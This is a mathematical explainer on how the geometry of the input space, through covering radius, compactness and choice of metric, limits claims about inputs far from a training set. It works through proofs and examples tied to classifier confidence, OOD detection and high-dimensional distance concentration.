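# How the geometry of the input space limits claims about points far from the training data

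## What does it mean for an input to be far from a training set?

A machine-learning system learns from a finite set of examples, its training set, and then receives inputs that are not in that set. Researchers often sort these inputs by their distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), for example, treats avoiding high-confidence predictions far from the training data as a minimal requirement for a classifier.

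Whether an input can be far from a training set depends on which inputs are possible and how the distance between them is measured. This geometry alone can settle whether a claim about far inputs is true. For any three points marked on an infinite line, there is another point at least 1,000 metres from all of them. A one-metre ruler has no such point, because no two points on it are more than a metre apart.

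### Inputs, distances and the covering radius

The input space, written X, is the set of all inputs that a system can receive. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls it the instance space. The training set S is a finite subset of X, however many examples it contains. "All inputs" can be ambiguous. For an image classifier, it could mean every list of real numbers that the classifier's arithmetic works on, which is an unbounded set, or only the lists that an image file can supply, which are bounded by a lowest and a highest brightness.

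A metric on the input space X is a rule that gives every pair of inputs a distance d(x, y). The distance is zero only when x and y are identical, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never shortens it (the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)). The same set can have many metrics. For example, the North Pole is about 20,000 km from the South Pole along the Earth's surface and about 12,700 km from it in a straight line through the interior, and both ways of measuring distance are metrics.

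The distance from an input x to the training set S, written d(x, S), is the distance from x to the nearest member of S. If the input space X is the set of buildings in a town, and S is the few that house a fire station, then d(x, S) is the distance from building x to its nearest station. The covering radius of S is the supremum (the least upper bound) of d(x, S) over all x in X, which in the town is the distance from the worst-served building to its nearest station. The diameter of X is the supremum of the distances between any two buildings. The covering radius can never exceed the diameter, because the stations are also buildings in X.

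For example, let the training set be S = {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, with the ordinary distance |x − y|. If X is the whole real line, the covering radius is infinite, because the point 0.9 + R lies exactly R from S for any positive R. If X is the interval [0, 1], only the two ends and the midpoints of the two gaps can be farthest from S. Their distances from S are 0.2 at 0, 0.15 at 0.35, 0.2 at 0.7 and 0.1 at 1. So the covering radius is 0.2, reached at 0 and at 0.7, while the diameter is 1. Since 0.7 lies between two training examples, an input can be among the farthest from the training data without being outside the range of that data.

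The definition needs a supremum because there may be no farthest point. For example, if S = {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} and x ranges over the open interval (0, 1), d(x, S) gets arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reaches it.

The terms "bounded", "finite" and "discrete" are easily confused. A space is bounded under a metric if all distances between its points are less than some finite number. The surface of the Earth is bounded, although it has infinitely many points. A finite space has a limited number of points, like the 10,000 settings of a four-digit combination lock, and every finite space is bounded. In a discrete space, each point has a neighbourhood that contains no other point. Sums of money in whole cents form a discrete space because each sum is separated from the next by one cent. There is no largest sum, so this space is neither finite nor bounded.

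A space is compact if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. A ruler that includes both its end marks is compact. If the end marks are removed, the points one half, three quarters, seven eighths of the way along, and so on, converge to an end mark that is no longer in the space, so the ruler is still bounded but not compact. In Euclidean space, a set is compact exactly when it is closed (contains all its limit points) and bounded. In other spaces, a closed and bounded set may not be compact.

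### Confidence

The property that researchers most often tie to distance is a classifier's confidence. A classifier with K classes computes one real number per class, f₁(x) to f_K(x), known as the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, it is 0.88; multiplying both logits by five raises it to 0.99995. With K classes, confidence can never drop below 1/K. Because the K probabilities always add up to one, softmax leaves no probability for "none of these" unless the designer adds a class for it.

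### What a claim about far inputs commits one to

The claim that a system misbehaves far from its training data could mean several things, and these meanings require the input space to have different properties.

One reading is that distance from the training set S has no upper limit, so for every R, some input is farther than R from S. This requires S to have an infinite covering radius. The condition holds for the three points when the input space is the real line and fails for the same points when it is [0, 1]. It does not depend on the learning system.

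A weaker claim fixes the distance R in advance, for example that some input is farther than 0.19 from the training set S. This claim holds even in a bounded space if the covering radius exceeds R. On [0, 1], the covering radius of S is 0.2, so some inputs are farther than 0.19 from S. Whether the claim holds now depends on the training set as well as the space. Adding training points at 0 and 0.7 reduces the covering radius to 0.15, which makes the claim false.

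A theorem of Hein and colleagues shows why the number matters. It concerns radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one centred on each training point x_l and narrower the larger γ is. Write α for the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability then lies within ε of 1/K, which is as unsure as a classifier can get, whenever

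$$d(x,S)^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With two classes, ε = 0.05, α = 10 and γ = 1, the inequality requires a distance of about 2.16 from S. No point of [0, 1] is that far away, so the theorem holds but covers no inputs in that interval. With γ = 120 and the same weights, the required distance drops to about 0.197, and the theorem covers a narrow range of inputs next to 0 and another around 0.7.

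The claim that most inputs are far from S requires a way of weighing inputs, such as a probability distribution or, if the space is finite, a plain count, because a metric alone doesn't define "most". Under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], 70% of inputs are farther than 0.05 from S, 40% are farther than 0.1, and 15% are farther than 0.15. The mean distance is 0.0875, less than half the covering radius. If the inputs instead all fall between 0.68 and 0.72, every one of them is at least 0.18 away. On the real line, the covering radius is infinite, but under a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, fewer than one input in a million is farther than 0.2 from S.

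The difference between the largest distance and the typical one matters in practice. In active learning, a learner picks examples from a finite pool for people to label. The core-set method picks them to keep the covering radius small, where the radius is the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest labelled point. The method is justified by a bound on the gap between the model's loss on the pool and its loss on the labelled sample. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found that the proof compares each pool point with its nearest labelled point and replaces every distance with the largest only at the end. In experiments on a Gaussian pool and two pools of digit images, selections with a smaller radius did not consistently have a smaller loss gap. On the image pools, choosing examples to keep the mean distance small gave higher accuracy than random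 sampling.

The largest distance can still be useful to someone worried about the single worst prediction. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) studies it under the name fill distance, and reports that making it small substantially reduces the largest prediction error on unlabelled points. The theory is weaker than the experiments because it connects fill distance only to the maximum expected error.

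The most demanding claims are about what happens in the limit, as the distance from the training data goes to infinity. They require an unbounded space, so that inputs can be arbitrarily far from S. Proofs also tend to need a route to follow, typically multiplying an input by larger and larger factors. Some unbounded spaces don't allow this. Amounts in whole cents have no upper limit, for example, but multiplying one cent by 1.5 doesn't give a whole number of cents. Hein and colleagues proved a limit claim about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks become arbitrarily confident along almost every route of this kind. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a limit guarantee in the opposite direction, in which an added class comes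 to dominate the original ones as the input moves away. A limit alone doesn't specify the distance involved, so confidence might pass 0.99 after two units or after two million.

### Raw inputs, supports and features

All the distances so far were between raw inputs, such as numbers on a line or the pixel values of two images. Researchers also measure distance in two other spaces, and an input can be far from the training set in one space and near it in another.

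The support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability, roughly the region where its draws can land. Suppose the three training points came from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Then the input 0.7 is 0.2 away from S but at distance zero from the support. Training points lie in the support (with probability one), so the distance to the support is never larger than the distance to S, and the difference between them reflects how coarse a sample S is. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) takes its covering radius over the support alone, which leaves out every input that the data distribution never produces. Equilbey takes it over a pool. A small covering radius over either set does not limit how far inputs elsewhere in the input space can be from S. Similarly, one of the assumptions that Garov and Chaudhuri study bounds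 the diameter of the training distribution's support, but the input space is still all of n-dimensional Euclidean space.

Many methods measure distance in feature space, inside the network. Each inner layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and these methods compare the feature vector of a new input with those of the training inputs, usually at the last layer before the logits. Different inputs can share a feature vector, so even inputs that are far apart can have features at distance zero. For example, suppose a layer leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces any larger number with 1. The input 1,000 is 999.1 away from S, but its feature is only 0.1 away from the nearest training feature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic way for this to happen. Training a model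 to separate trucks from cars does not require it to represent what sets a dog apart from both, so a dog's features may end up looking like a truck's.

### Far and out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. This definition doesn't involve distance. Suppose again that the training data is uniform on [0, 1], and that a second source produces only numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. An input of 0.5 from the second source is OOD even though it coincides with a training example. If the original source produces 0.7, that input is in-distribution, yet no point in the interval is farther from S.

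Low confidence is a common signal for flagging an input as OOD. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) still uses it as one of two scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its best method reaches an AUROC of 87.0% when the unfamiliar images come from the related set CIFAR-100 and 94.3% when they come from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. (AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.) But as Li and colleagues point out, low confidence indicates doubt about which known label fits. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals.

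Garov and Chaudhuri assume, in their far-OOD setting, that every point in the support of the training distribution is more than a fixed distance τ from every point in the support of the OOD distribution. Other authors use the term much more loosely. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) applies it to images whose semantic labels and styles clearly differ from those of the training images. Benchmarks use it as a label for a list of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, *RankOOD* (2025) classes CIFAR-100 and TIN as near-OOD, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD, without specifying a τ. At a true-positive rate of 95%, one detector in its comparison, MDSEns, has a false-positive rate of 1.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 94.2% on the scenes of Places365, although both datasets are classed as far-OOD.

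## When can a point lie arbitrarily far from a training set?

A claim about inputs "arbitrarily far" from the training set S requires S to have an infinite covering radius, unlike a claim with a fixed threshold such as τ. Whether the radius is infinite depends on the input space and its metric, not on which finite set of examples S contains.

### The criterion

For a finite, non-empty training set S, there are inputs arbitrarily far from S exactly when the input space X is unbounded. The proof only needs the triangle inequality. Let R be the covering radius of S, and take any two inputs x and y. Let s be the training example nearest to x, and t the one nearest to y. The detour from x to y through s and t is at least as long as the direct route, so

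$$d(x,y) \le d(x,s) + d(s,t) + d(t,y) \le R + \operatorname{diam}(S) + R$$

This holds for every pair of inputs, and R can never exceed the diameter of X. Together, these facts give

$$R \le \operatorname{diam}(X) \le 2R + \operatorname{diam}(S)$$

Let R be the supremum of the distances from points in the input space X to their nearest points in the training set S. Then R ≤ diam(X) ≤ 2R + diam(S). S is finite, so its diameter is too, and R is therefore finite exactly when X is bounded. For the training set {0.2, 0.5, 0.9} in the interval [0, 1], R is 0.2, diam(X) is 1, and 2R + diam(S) is 1.1.

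An unbounded input space contains points arbitrarily far from the training set, however much data we collect, because any training set is finite and so has an infinite covering radius.

The argument also works for an infinite set S if S is bounded (with a small margin for error, since x may have no nearest point in S). It fails if S is unbounded. For example, every real number is within 1/2 of an integer, so the integers have a covering radius of 1/2 in the unbounded real line. Training sets are finite, but the support of a distribution can be infinite. The support of a normal distribution is the whole real line, so every input is at distance zero from the support, while some inputs are arbitrarily far from any finite sample. This is one reason to check whether a theorem measures distance to the training examples or to the support.

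### Compact, discrete and finite spaces

Any bounded space has a finite covering radius. If the space is also compact, some input actually lies at that distance. Dacar (2012), in *Characterizations of Compact Metric Spaces*, proves the two facts behind this. One is that moving an input by some amount changes its distance to a set by at most that amount:

$$|d(x,S) - d(y,S)| \le d(x,y)$$

This makes d(x, S) a continuous function of x, and a continuous real-valued function on a compact space has a maximum. Some sequence of inputs has distances from S that approach the supremum. Compactness gives a subsequence that converges to an input, and by continuity the distance of that input from S equals the supremum. On an open interval there may be no maximum, because the sequence may converge to a missing endpoint.

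A discrete input space may or may not contain points arbitrarily far from the training set, depending on the metric. The integers with the usual distance |x − y| are discrete and unbounded, so any finite set of them has an infinite covering radius. The same is true of texts of unlimited length under edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. But the integers also have the 0-1 metric, under which any two different points are at distance 1. This is a metric because any detour between two different points includes at least one step of length 1. Under this metric, every integer outside the training set is at distance exactly 1 from it.

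Both metrics give the integers the same topology, in which a sequence converges only if it is eventually constant, but only the 0-1 metric rules out inputs arbitrarily far from the training set. Under the 0-1 metric, an input's distance from the training set depends only on whether the input is in the set. Every new input is therefore far if the threshold τ is below 1, and no input is far if τ is 1 or more.

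Dacar distinguishes discrete spaces from uniformly discrete ones, in which any two different points are at least some fixed positive distance apart. The integers are uniformly discrete under both metrics. Under the ordinary distance, the points 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on form a bounded space that is discrete but not uniformly discrete, because the gaps between them shrink towards zero. So a discrete space can be unbounded, bounded with fixed gaps, or bounded with vanishing gaps.

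The combination lock has finitely many settings, so there are only finitely many distances between them. No setting can therefore be arbitrarily far from the others, whichever metric is used.

*Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* notes that a finite discrete space is always compact and an infinite one never is, but that adding one element, ∞, to an infinite discrete space makes it compact. For the positive integers, one can picture this by placing each n at 1/n on a ruler and ∞ at 0. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … then converges to ∞, and no two points are more than 1 apart.

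### Metrics that remove every far point

The integers are not a special case. Any metric d can be replaced with one that never exceeds 1 and yields the same convergent sequences. Two common choices are

$$d_1(x,y) = \min(d(x,y),\,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_2(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)}{1+d(x,y)}$$

The capped metric d₁ leaves distances below 1 unchanged and replaces every larger one with 1. The metric d₂ compresses all distances into the range from 0 to 1, so that 1 becomes 0.5, 9 becomes 0.9 and 999 becomes 0.999.

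Both satisfy the triangle inequality. For d₁, if either leg of a detour has length 1, the detour is already as long as any direct route can be. If neither does, the legs have their original lengths, and capping can only shorten the direct route. For d₂, write a and b for the original lengths of the two legs. The direct route is at most a + b long, and

$$\frac{a+b}{1+a+b} = \frac{a}{1+a+b} + \frac{b}{1+a+b} \le \frac{a}{1+a} + \frac{b}{1+b}$$

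Convergence depends only on small distances, and a distance shrinks to zero under d exactly when it does under d₁ and d₂. Both metrics therefore yield the same topology as d, which makes them compatible with it. *Compactness of any Countable Product of Compact Metric Spaces in Product Topology* (2021) gives a more general recipe that applies a suitable function to the original distance to produce a bounded metric.

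On the real line with S = {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, the covering radius drops from infinity to 1 under either metric. Under d₁, every input from 1.9 upwards is at distance 1 from S, so 2 is as far away as 2,000,000. Under d₂, no input reaches distance 1, and 2,000,000 is still farther from S than 2 is.

d₂ preserves the ranking of inputs by distance. A detector that flags the 5% of test inputs farthest from S flags the same inputs under d and d₂, and has the same AUROC. But the claim that some inputs are arbitrarily far from S is true under d and false under d₂. So for a method that uses only the ranking, the truth of the claim depends on a choice between d and d₂ that doesn't affect the method's output.

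### When no choice of metric can help

A metrizable space is one whose topology comes from some metric. Every such space has a compatible metric that is bounded, but some have no unbounded one. A metrizable space is compact if and only if every compatible metric on it is bounded. This theorem is an exercise in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*, and a set of solutions, *Munkres §35* (2004), contains the proof.

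If the input space X is compact, every compatible metric d on X is bounded. Let x₀ be any input. The distance d(x, x₀) is a continuous function of x, and since X is compact, this distance never exceeds some finite number C. By the triangle inequality, any two inputs are at most 2C apart.

For the other direction, suppose that X is not compact, and let d be any compatible metric. Some sequence in X has no convergent subsequence. No point occurs in it infinitely often, because the repeated terms would form a convergent subsequence, so we can choose a subsequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of distinct points. The set A of these points is closed and discrete, since any accumulation point of A would be the limit of a subsequence.

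Now define f(xₙ) = n. This function is continuous on A, as every function on a discrete set is. The Tietze extension theorem, a standard result, extends a continuous real-valued function from a closed subset of a metric space to the whole space. It therefore gives a continuous function f on X that still takes the value n at xₙ. The new metric is

$$D(x,y) = d(x,y) + |f(x) - f(y)|$$

D is symmetric, is zero only for identical inputs, and obeys the triangle inequality because both of its terms do. It induces the same topology as d. Any sequence that converges to x under D also converges to x under d, because D is never smaller than d. If a sequence converges to x under d, the values of f along it converge to f(x) by continuity, so it also converges to x under D. D is unbounded because D(x₁, xₙ) is at least n − 1.

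The open interval (0, 1) is an example of this construction. The points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … have no limit in the interval, since 0 is not part of it. The function f(x) = 1/x − 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3, … at these points and is already continuous on the whole interval. Under the metric |x − y| + |1/x − 1/y|, the inputs 0.5 and 0.001 are about 998.5 apart, although they are less than 0.5 apart under the usual metric |x − y|.

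Hausdorff's extension theorem gives another way to get an unbounded metric. The theorem, which *An isometric extensor of metrics* (2024) generalises, extends any compatible metric on a closed subset to a compatible metric on the whole space, so one can set the distance between xₘ and xₙ to |m − n| and extend that. Dacar avoids Tietze's theorem when the space contains infinitely many points that are all at least some ε > 0 apart. He builds f by adding "tent" functions, one centred on each point, with heights 1, 2, 3 and so on and a base radius of ε/4. The tents are too far apart to overlap, so f is continuous, and their increasing heights make it unbounded.

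*Bornologies and Kuratowski-Painlevé Convergence to the Empty Set Revisited* (Beyer de Ryke and Beer, 2026) cites Ryszard Engelking's textbook *General Topology* for the companion theorem that a metrizable space is compact exactly when every compatible metric is complete. A metric is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

Beyer de Ryke and Beer also point out how much freedom remains when a space is not compact. There are then uncountably many different families of sets that could count as the bounded ones, each coming from some compatible metric. A theorem that Sze-Tsen Hu published in 1949 describes these families. Suppose a family of sets covers the space, and contains every subset of its members and every union of finitely many of them. It is the family of bounded sets for some compatible metric if and only if two conditions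 hold:

- The family has a countable list of members such that every member fits inside one on the list.
- The closure of each member lies in the interior of another member.

So one can choose, within wide limits, the directions in which inputs count as far. For example, take the real line with the metric

$$\min(|x-y|,\,1) + |\max(x,0) - \max(y,0)|$$

Under this metric, if the training set is S = {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, the input 1,000,000 is about a million units from S, while −1,000,000 is only 1.2 units away. The metric gives the line its usual topology, but only large positive inputs are far from S.

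The theorem covers only compatible metrics. Without that restriction, even the closed interval [0, 1] has an unbounded metric. One example assigns the label 1/x to each x above 0 and the label 0 to 0, and defines the distance between two inputs as the absolute difference between their labels. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses, pure black (0) is 1 unit from pure white (1) but 1,000 units from a nearly black 0.001. The sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, … no longer converges to 0. Someone who wants nearly identical brightnesses to be close has good reason to reject such a metric. On a compact space, rejecting all incompatible metrics leaves only bounded ones.

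### Pixel values as log-odds

A familiar transformation shows how much can depend on the edge of a space. Suppose that an image has n pixel values, each strictly between 0 and 1, so that the input space is the open cube (0, 1)ⁿ. Replace each value p with its log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds transformation maps 0.5 to 0, 0.99 to about 4.6, 0.9999 to about 9.2 and 0.999999 to about 13.8. The transformation and its inverse are continuous, so the Euclidean distance between log-odds is a compatible metric on the open cube. This metric is unbounded because the log-odds cover all of n-dimensional Euclidean space.

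With one-pixel images and the training set {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, changing the metric reverses which of the inputs 0.7 and 0.999999 is farther from the training set, even though the images stay the same. In ordinary distance, 0.7 is 0.2 away and 0.999999 is about 0.1 away. In log-odds, the distances are about 0.85 and 11.6.

If we add the faces of the cube, pixels can be exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds of these values are infinite, so the formula no longer defines a metric. The closed cube is compact, so by the theorem no formula can define a compatible metric that is unbounded. The open and closed cubes differ only in their boundary points, and both have Euclidean diameter √n.

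Digital images add a further limit. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible levels, k = 0 to 255. If each level is mapped to (k + 0.5)/256 to keep the values away from 0 and 1, the log-odds run from about −6.24 to 6.24, so no two settings of a pixel are more than about 12.5 apart. The finite set of images that the files can store therefore has no arbitrarily far inputs under the log-odds metric, even though the continuous open cube does.

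### Changes of metric that preserve far points

Some changes of metric can't create or remove arbitrarily far inputs. Suppose there are two positive constants, c and C, such that for every pair of inputs

$$c\,d(x,y) \le d'(x,y) \le C\,d(x,y)$$

Every distance from the training set then changes by a factor between c and C, and so does the covering radius. The radius is therefore infinite under d′ exactly when it is infinite under d. Mathematicians call two such metrics bi-Lipschitz equivalent. More generally, a map g from one metric space to another is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between g(x) and g(y) always lies between c and C times the distance between x and y.

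For vectors of n numbers, Euclidean distance is at least as large as the largest difference in any single coordinate and at most √n times as large. Switching between these two measures can change a distance considerably when n is large, but it can't make a bounded set of vectors unbounded.

The capped metric fails the lower inequality on the real line. Two points a million units apart are 1 unit apart after capping, and the ratio of capped to ordinary distance approaches 0 as the points move farther apart, so no positive c works. The log-odds metric fails the upper inequality because the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4 but grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. If every pixel stays between 0.01 and 0.99, the slope is at most about 101, and the log-odds metric is bi-Lipschitz equivalent to the ordinary one.

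A change of metric can keep an infinite covering radius infinite without being bi-Lipschitz. For example, replacing d with √d on the real line is not bi-Lipschitz, because the ratio √d/d has no positive lower bound, but an infinite covering radius stays infinite. The new metric only has to keep bounded sets bounded and unbounded sets unbounded, and a bi-Lipschitz change is a simple way to guarantee this.

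### Why a bound needs a length scale

Multiplying a metric by a positive constant is a bi-Lipschitz change, so it doesn't affect whether arbitrarily far inputs exist, but it rescales every distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, distances between the same images are 255 times larger. A compact space is bounded under each compatible metric, but no single number bounds it under all of them.

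Even if every input is within 0.2 of the training set, we can't tell whether that is close without comparing 0.2 to another length. That length could be the typical gap between training examples, or the distance over which the system's output changes noticeably. A threshold τ for far-OOD inputs needs the same kind of comparison.

The radial basis function networks of Hein and colleagues have such a length built in, because their bumps are about 1/√γ wide. In the earlier example, the guarantee of low confidence starts about 2.16 widths from S for both γ = 1 and γ = 120. But more widths fit into the interval [0, 1] when γ is larger, so the covering radius of S is 0.2 widths for γ = 1 and 2.19 widths for γ = 120.

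The table lists the covering radius of a finite, non-empty training set in several spaces. "Euclidean" refers to the ordinary distance d, the capped metric is min(d, 1), and the compressed metric is d/(1 + d).

| Input space | Metric | Compact? | Covering radius | Is there a farthest input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors of n real numbers | Euclidean | No | Infinite | No |
| All vectors of n real numbers | Capped | No | 1 | Yes |
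| All vectors of n real numbers | Compressed | No | 1 | No |
| Closed cube [0, 1]ⁿ | Any compatible metric | Yes | Finite | Yes |
| Open cube (0, 1)ⁿ | Euclidean | No | Finite | Depends on the training set |
| Open cube (0, 1)ⁿ | Log-odds | No | Infinite | No |
| Integers | Usual distance | No | Infinite | No |
| Integers | 0-1 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Any finite set | Any metric | Yes | Finite | Yes |

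## If distances are bounded, is every input close to the training set?

A bounded input space has a finite covering radius, but that radius can still be large. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, one can prove by counting that in a cube with thousands of dimensions, no training set of realistic size has a smaller covering radius than a single point at the centre.

### How many points cover a cube?

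The covering number of a space at radius r is the smallest number of points such that every point of the space lies within r of at least one of them. For a covering radius, we instead fix the points and find the distance. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* also uses the name "metric entropy" for covering numbers.

Take the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, whose points are lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. In the maximum norm, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within r of a training example then form a smaller cube with side 2r and volume (2r)ᵈ, part of which may stick out of the big cube. N such cubes have a total volume of at most N(2r)ᵈ. The big cube has volume 1, so they can cover it only if

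$$N(2r)^d \ge 1, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad r \ge \tfrac{1}{2}N^{-1/d}$$

With 100 points, the lower bound on r is 0.005 in one dimension and 0.315 in ten. CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and the bound is about 0.498. A single mid-grey image, with every value at 0.5, already has a covering radius of 0.5, because no value between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 by more than that.

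The corners of the cube, where every value is 0 or 1, rule out even the remaining improvement of 0.002. Any two corners are at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality each training image can be less than 0.5 from at most one corner. The cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵, so any training set with fewer images than that has a covering radius of at least 0.5.

Small radii require far more points. At r = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale, the volume bound requires about 10³⁶⁹⁴ points. A regular grid with 16 values per coordinate covers the cube at this radius with 16³⁰⁷² points, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹.

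The volume argument also supports the claim that most inputs are far from the training set. At most a fraction N(2r)ᵈ of the cube lies within r of the training set. For r = 0.49 and the numbers above, that fraction is about 6 × 10⁻²³. Distances within the cube are bounded, but almost all images in it, by volume, are more than 0.49 from every training image. However, an image drawn uniformly from the cube looks like coloured static, so we can conclude little from this about the images that a camera produces.

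### When all distances become nearly equal

A training example can be the nearest one without being much nearer than the others. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition under which this happens. They draw a fixed number of data points and an independent query point in a space of dimension m, and write D_min and D_max for the distances from the query to its nearest and farthest data points. Let d_m be the distance from the query to one random data point, and p any positive constant. If

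$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{d_m^{\,p}}{E[d_m^{\,p}]}\right) = 0$$

then for every ε > 0, the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε)D_min tends to 1.

The proof uses the fact that the ratio in brackets always has mean 1. If its variance vanishes, the ratio therefore converges to 1 in probability. Since the number of data points is fixed, the ratios for all of them converge to 1 together, including those for the nearest and farthest points.

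For example, suppose that all coordinates are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The squared difference between two points in one coordinate has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Summing over m coordinates multiplies both by m, so for p = 2 the variance in the condition is 1.4/m, which tends to zero as m grows. If instead each point has the same value in all its coordinates, the data lie on the diagonal of the cube. The squared distance is then m times the squared difference in one coordinate, so adding dimensions scales all distances by the same factor, and the variance in the condition stays at 1.4 for every m.

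Distances can become more similar as dimensions are added even when the coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues ran 1,000 queries against a million random points. With uniform, independent coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Data in which each coordinate included half of the previous one behaved almost the same way. Data on a two-dimensional plane, with all coordinates determined by two random numbers, behaved like two-dimensional data no matter how many coordinates it had.

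In a moderate number of dimensions, the nearest of many points can still be noticeably nearer than average. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that, with 10,000 random points in [0, 1]⁵⁰, the median Euclidean distance from a query to its nearest point was 1.97, only about a third less than the mean distance of 2.87 between two random points. In 10,000 dimensions, according to *A Note on Approximate Nearest Neighbor Methods*, an arbitrary point in a database is likely to be at most 10% farther from the query than the nearest point is.

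"Nearly equal" here refers to the ratio of distances, and the difference between them can behave otherwise. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied the family of distances

$$L_k(x,y) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i-y_i|^k\right)^{1/k}$$

which includes Manhattan distance (k = 1) and Euclidean distance (k = 2). For points whose coordinates are independent draws from one distribution, the expected gap D_max − D_min scales as d^(1/k − 1/2). It therefore grows like √d for Manhattan distance, stays bounded for Euclidean distance, and shrinks towards zero for k = 3 or more. Divided by D_min, the gap shrinks like 1/√d in all these cases. A smaller k still helps at a given dimension: with ten uniform points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave a larger relative gap than Euclidean distance in 97.1% of 1,000 trials.

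Real data may avoid the concentration of distances because they have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few quantities determine most of the variation between data points. In the extreme case of points on a plane, two coordinates determine all of it. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) found that dependence between dimensions slows the concentration of distances, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that many high-dimensional datasets used in practice have low intrinsic dimension. But "low dimension" has several definitions, and not all of them rule out concentration. Beyer and colleagues give the corners of the cube as a counterexample. The corners have fractal dimension zero because there are finitely many of them, yet random corners are one of the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search.

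Clustered data are another exception, because a query inside a tight cluster is clearly closer to that cluster than to the rest of the data. Beyer and colleagues add that this advantage disappears if the query falls outside every cluster, because its distances to the clusters become nearly equal. The exception is therefore of limited help with unfamiliar inputs, which may not lie in any cluster of training data.

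Nearly equal distances can carry information. If all distances from a query lie between 99 and 101, their order might still reflect which data points resemble it. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that the right test is whether distances are informative about the underlying truth, which concentration alone doesn't determine. However, *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) warns that when distances between a language model's internal vectors concentrate, a few "hubs" can become the nearest neighbours of many other vectors without being meaningfully close to them.

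### Close to every large set, far from every small one

Results on concentration of measure seem to contradict the counting argument. Consider all strings of 10,000 bits, each equally likely, and measure the distance between two strings by the number of positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance). For any set that contains at least half of the strings, at least 98% of all strings are within 200 bit flips of the set. But if we pick any million strings in advance, a random string has a probability of over 99% of being more than 4,690 flips from every one of them.

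Both facts follow from the same kind of inequality. Suppose that f is a function of n independent inputs, and that changing one input changes f by at most 1. If a is the mean of f, McDiarmid's inequality states that

$$P(f \ge a+t) \le e^{-2t^2/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(f \le a-t) \le e^{-2t^2/n}$$

Sen (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, proves this for bit strings by fixing the bits one at a time. Fixing each bit moves the expected value of f up or down by at most 1/2. Most of these movements cancel, so their total is typically of order √n/2. For n = 10,000 that is 50, although f could in principle vary by 10,000.

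For the first fact, let f(x) be the distance from x to the set A. Flipping one bit changes f by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Every string in A has f = 0, and A contains at least half of the strings. Setting t = a in the second inequality gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \le P(f \le 0) \le e^{-2a^2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln 2}{2}} \approx 59$$

The mean distance to A is therefore at most 59 flips. A distance of 200 is at least 141 above the mean, so by the first inequality, the probability that a string is 200 or more flips from A is at most e^(−2 · 141²/10000), or about 1.9%. At least 98.1% of strings are therefore within 200 flips of A.

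For example, let A contain every string with at most 5,000 ones. A random string has about 5,000 ones, give or take 50, so about 99.997% of strings are within 200 flips of A.

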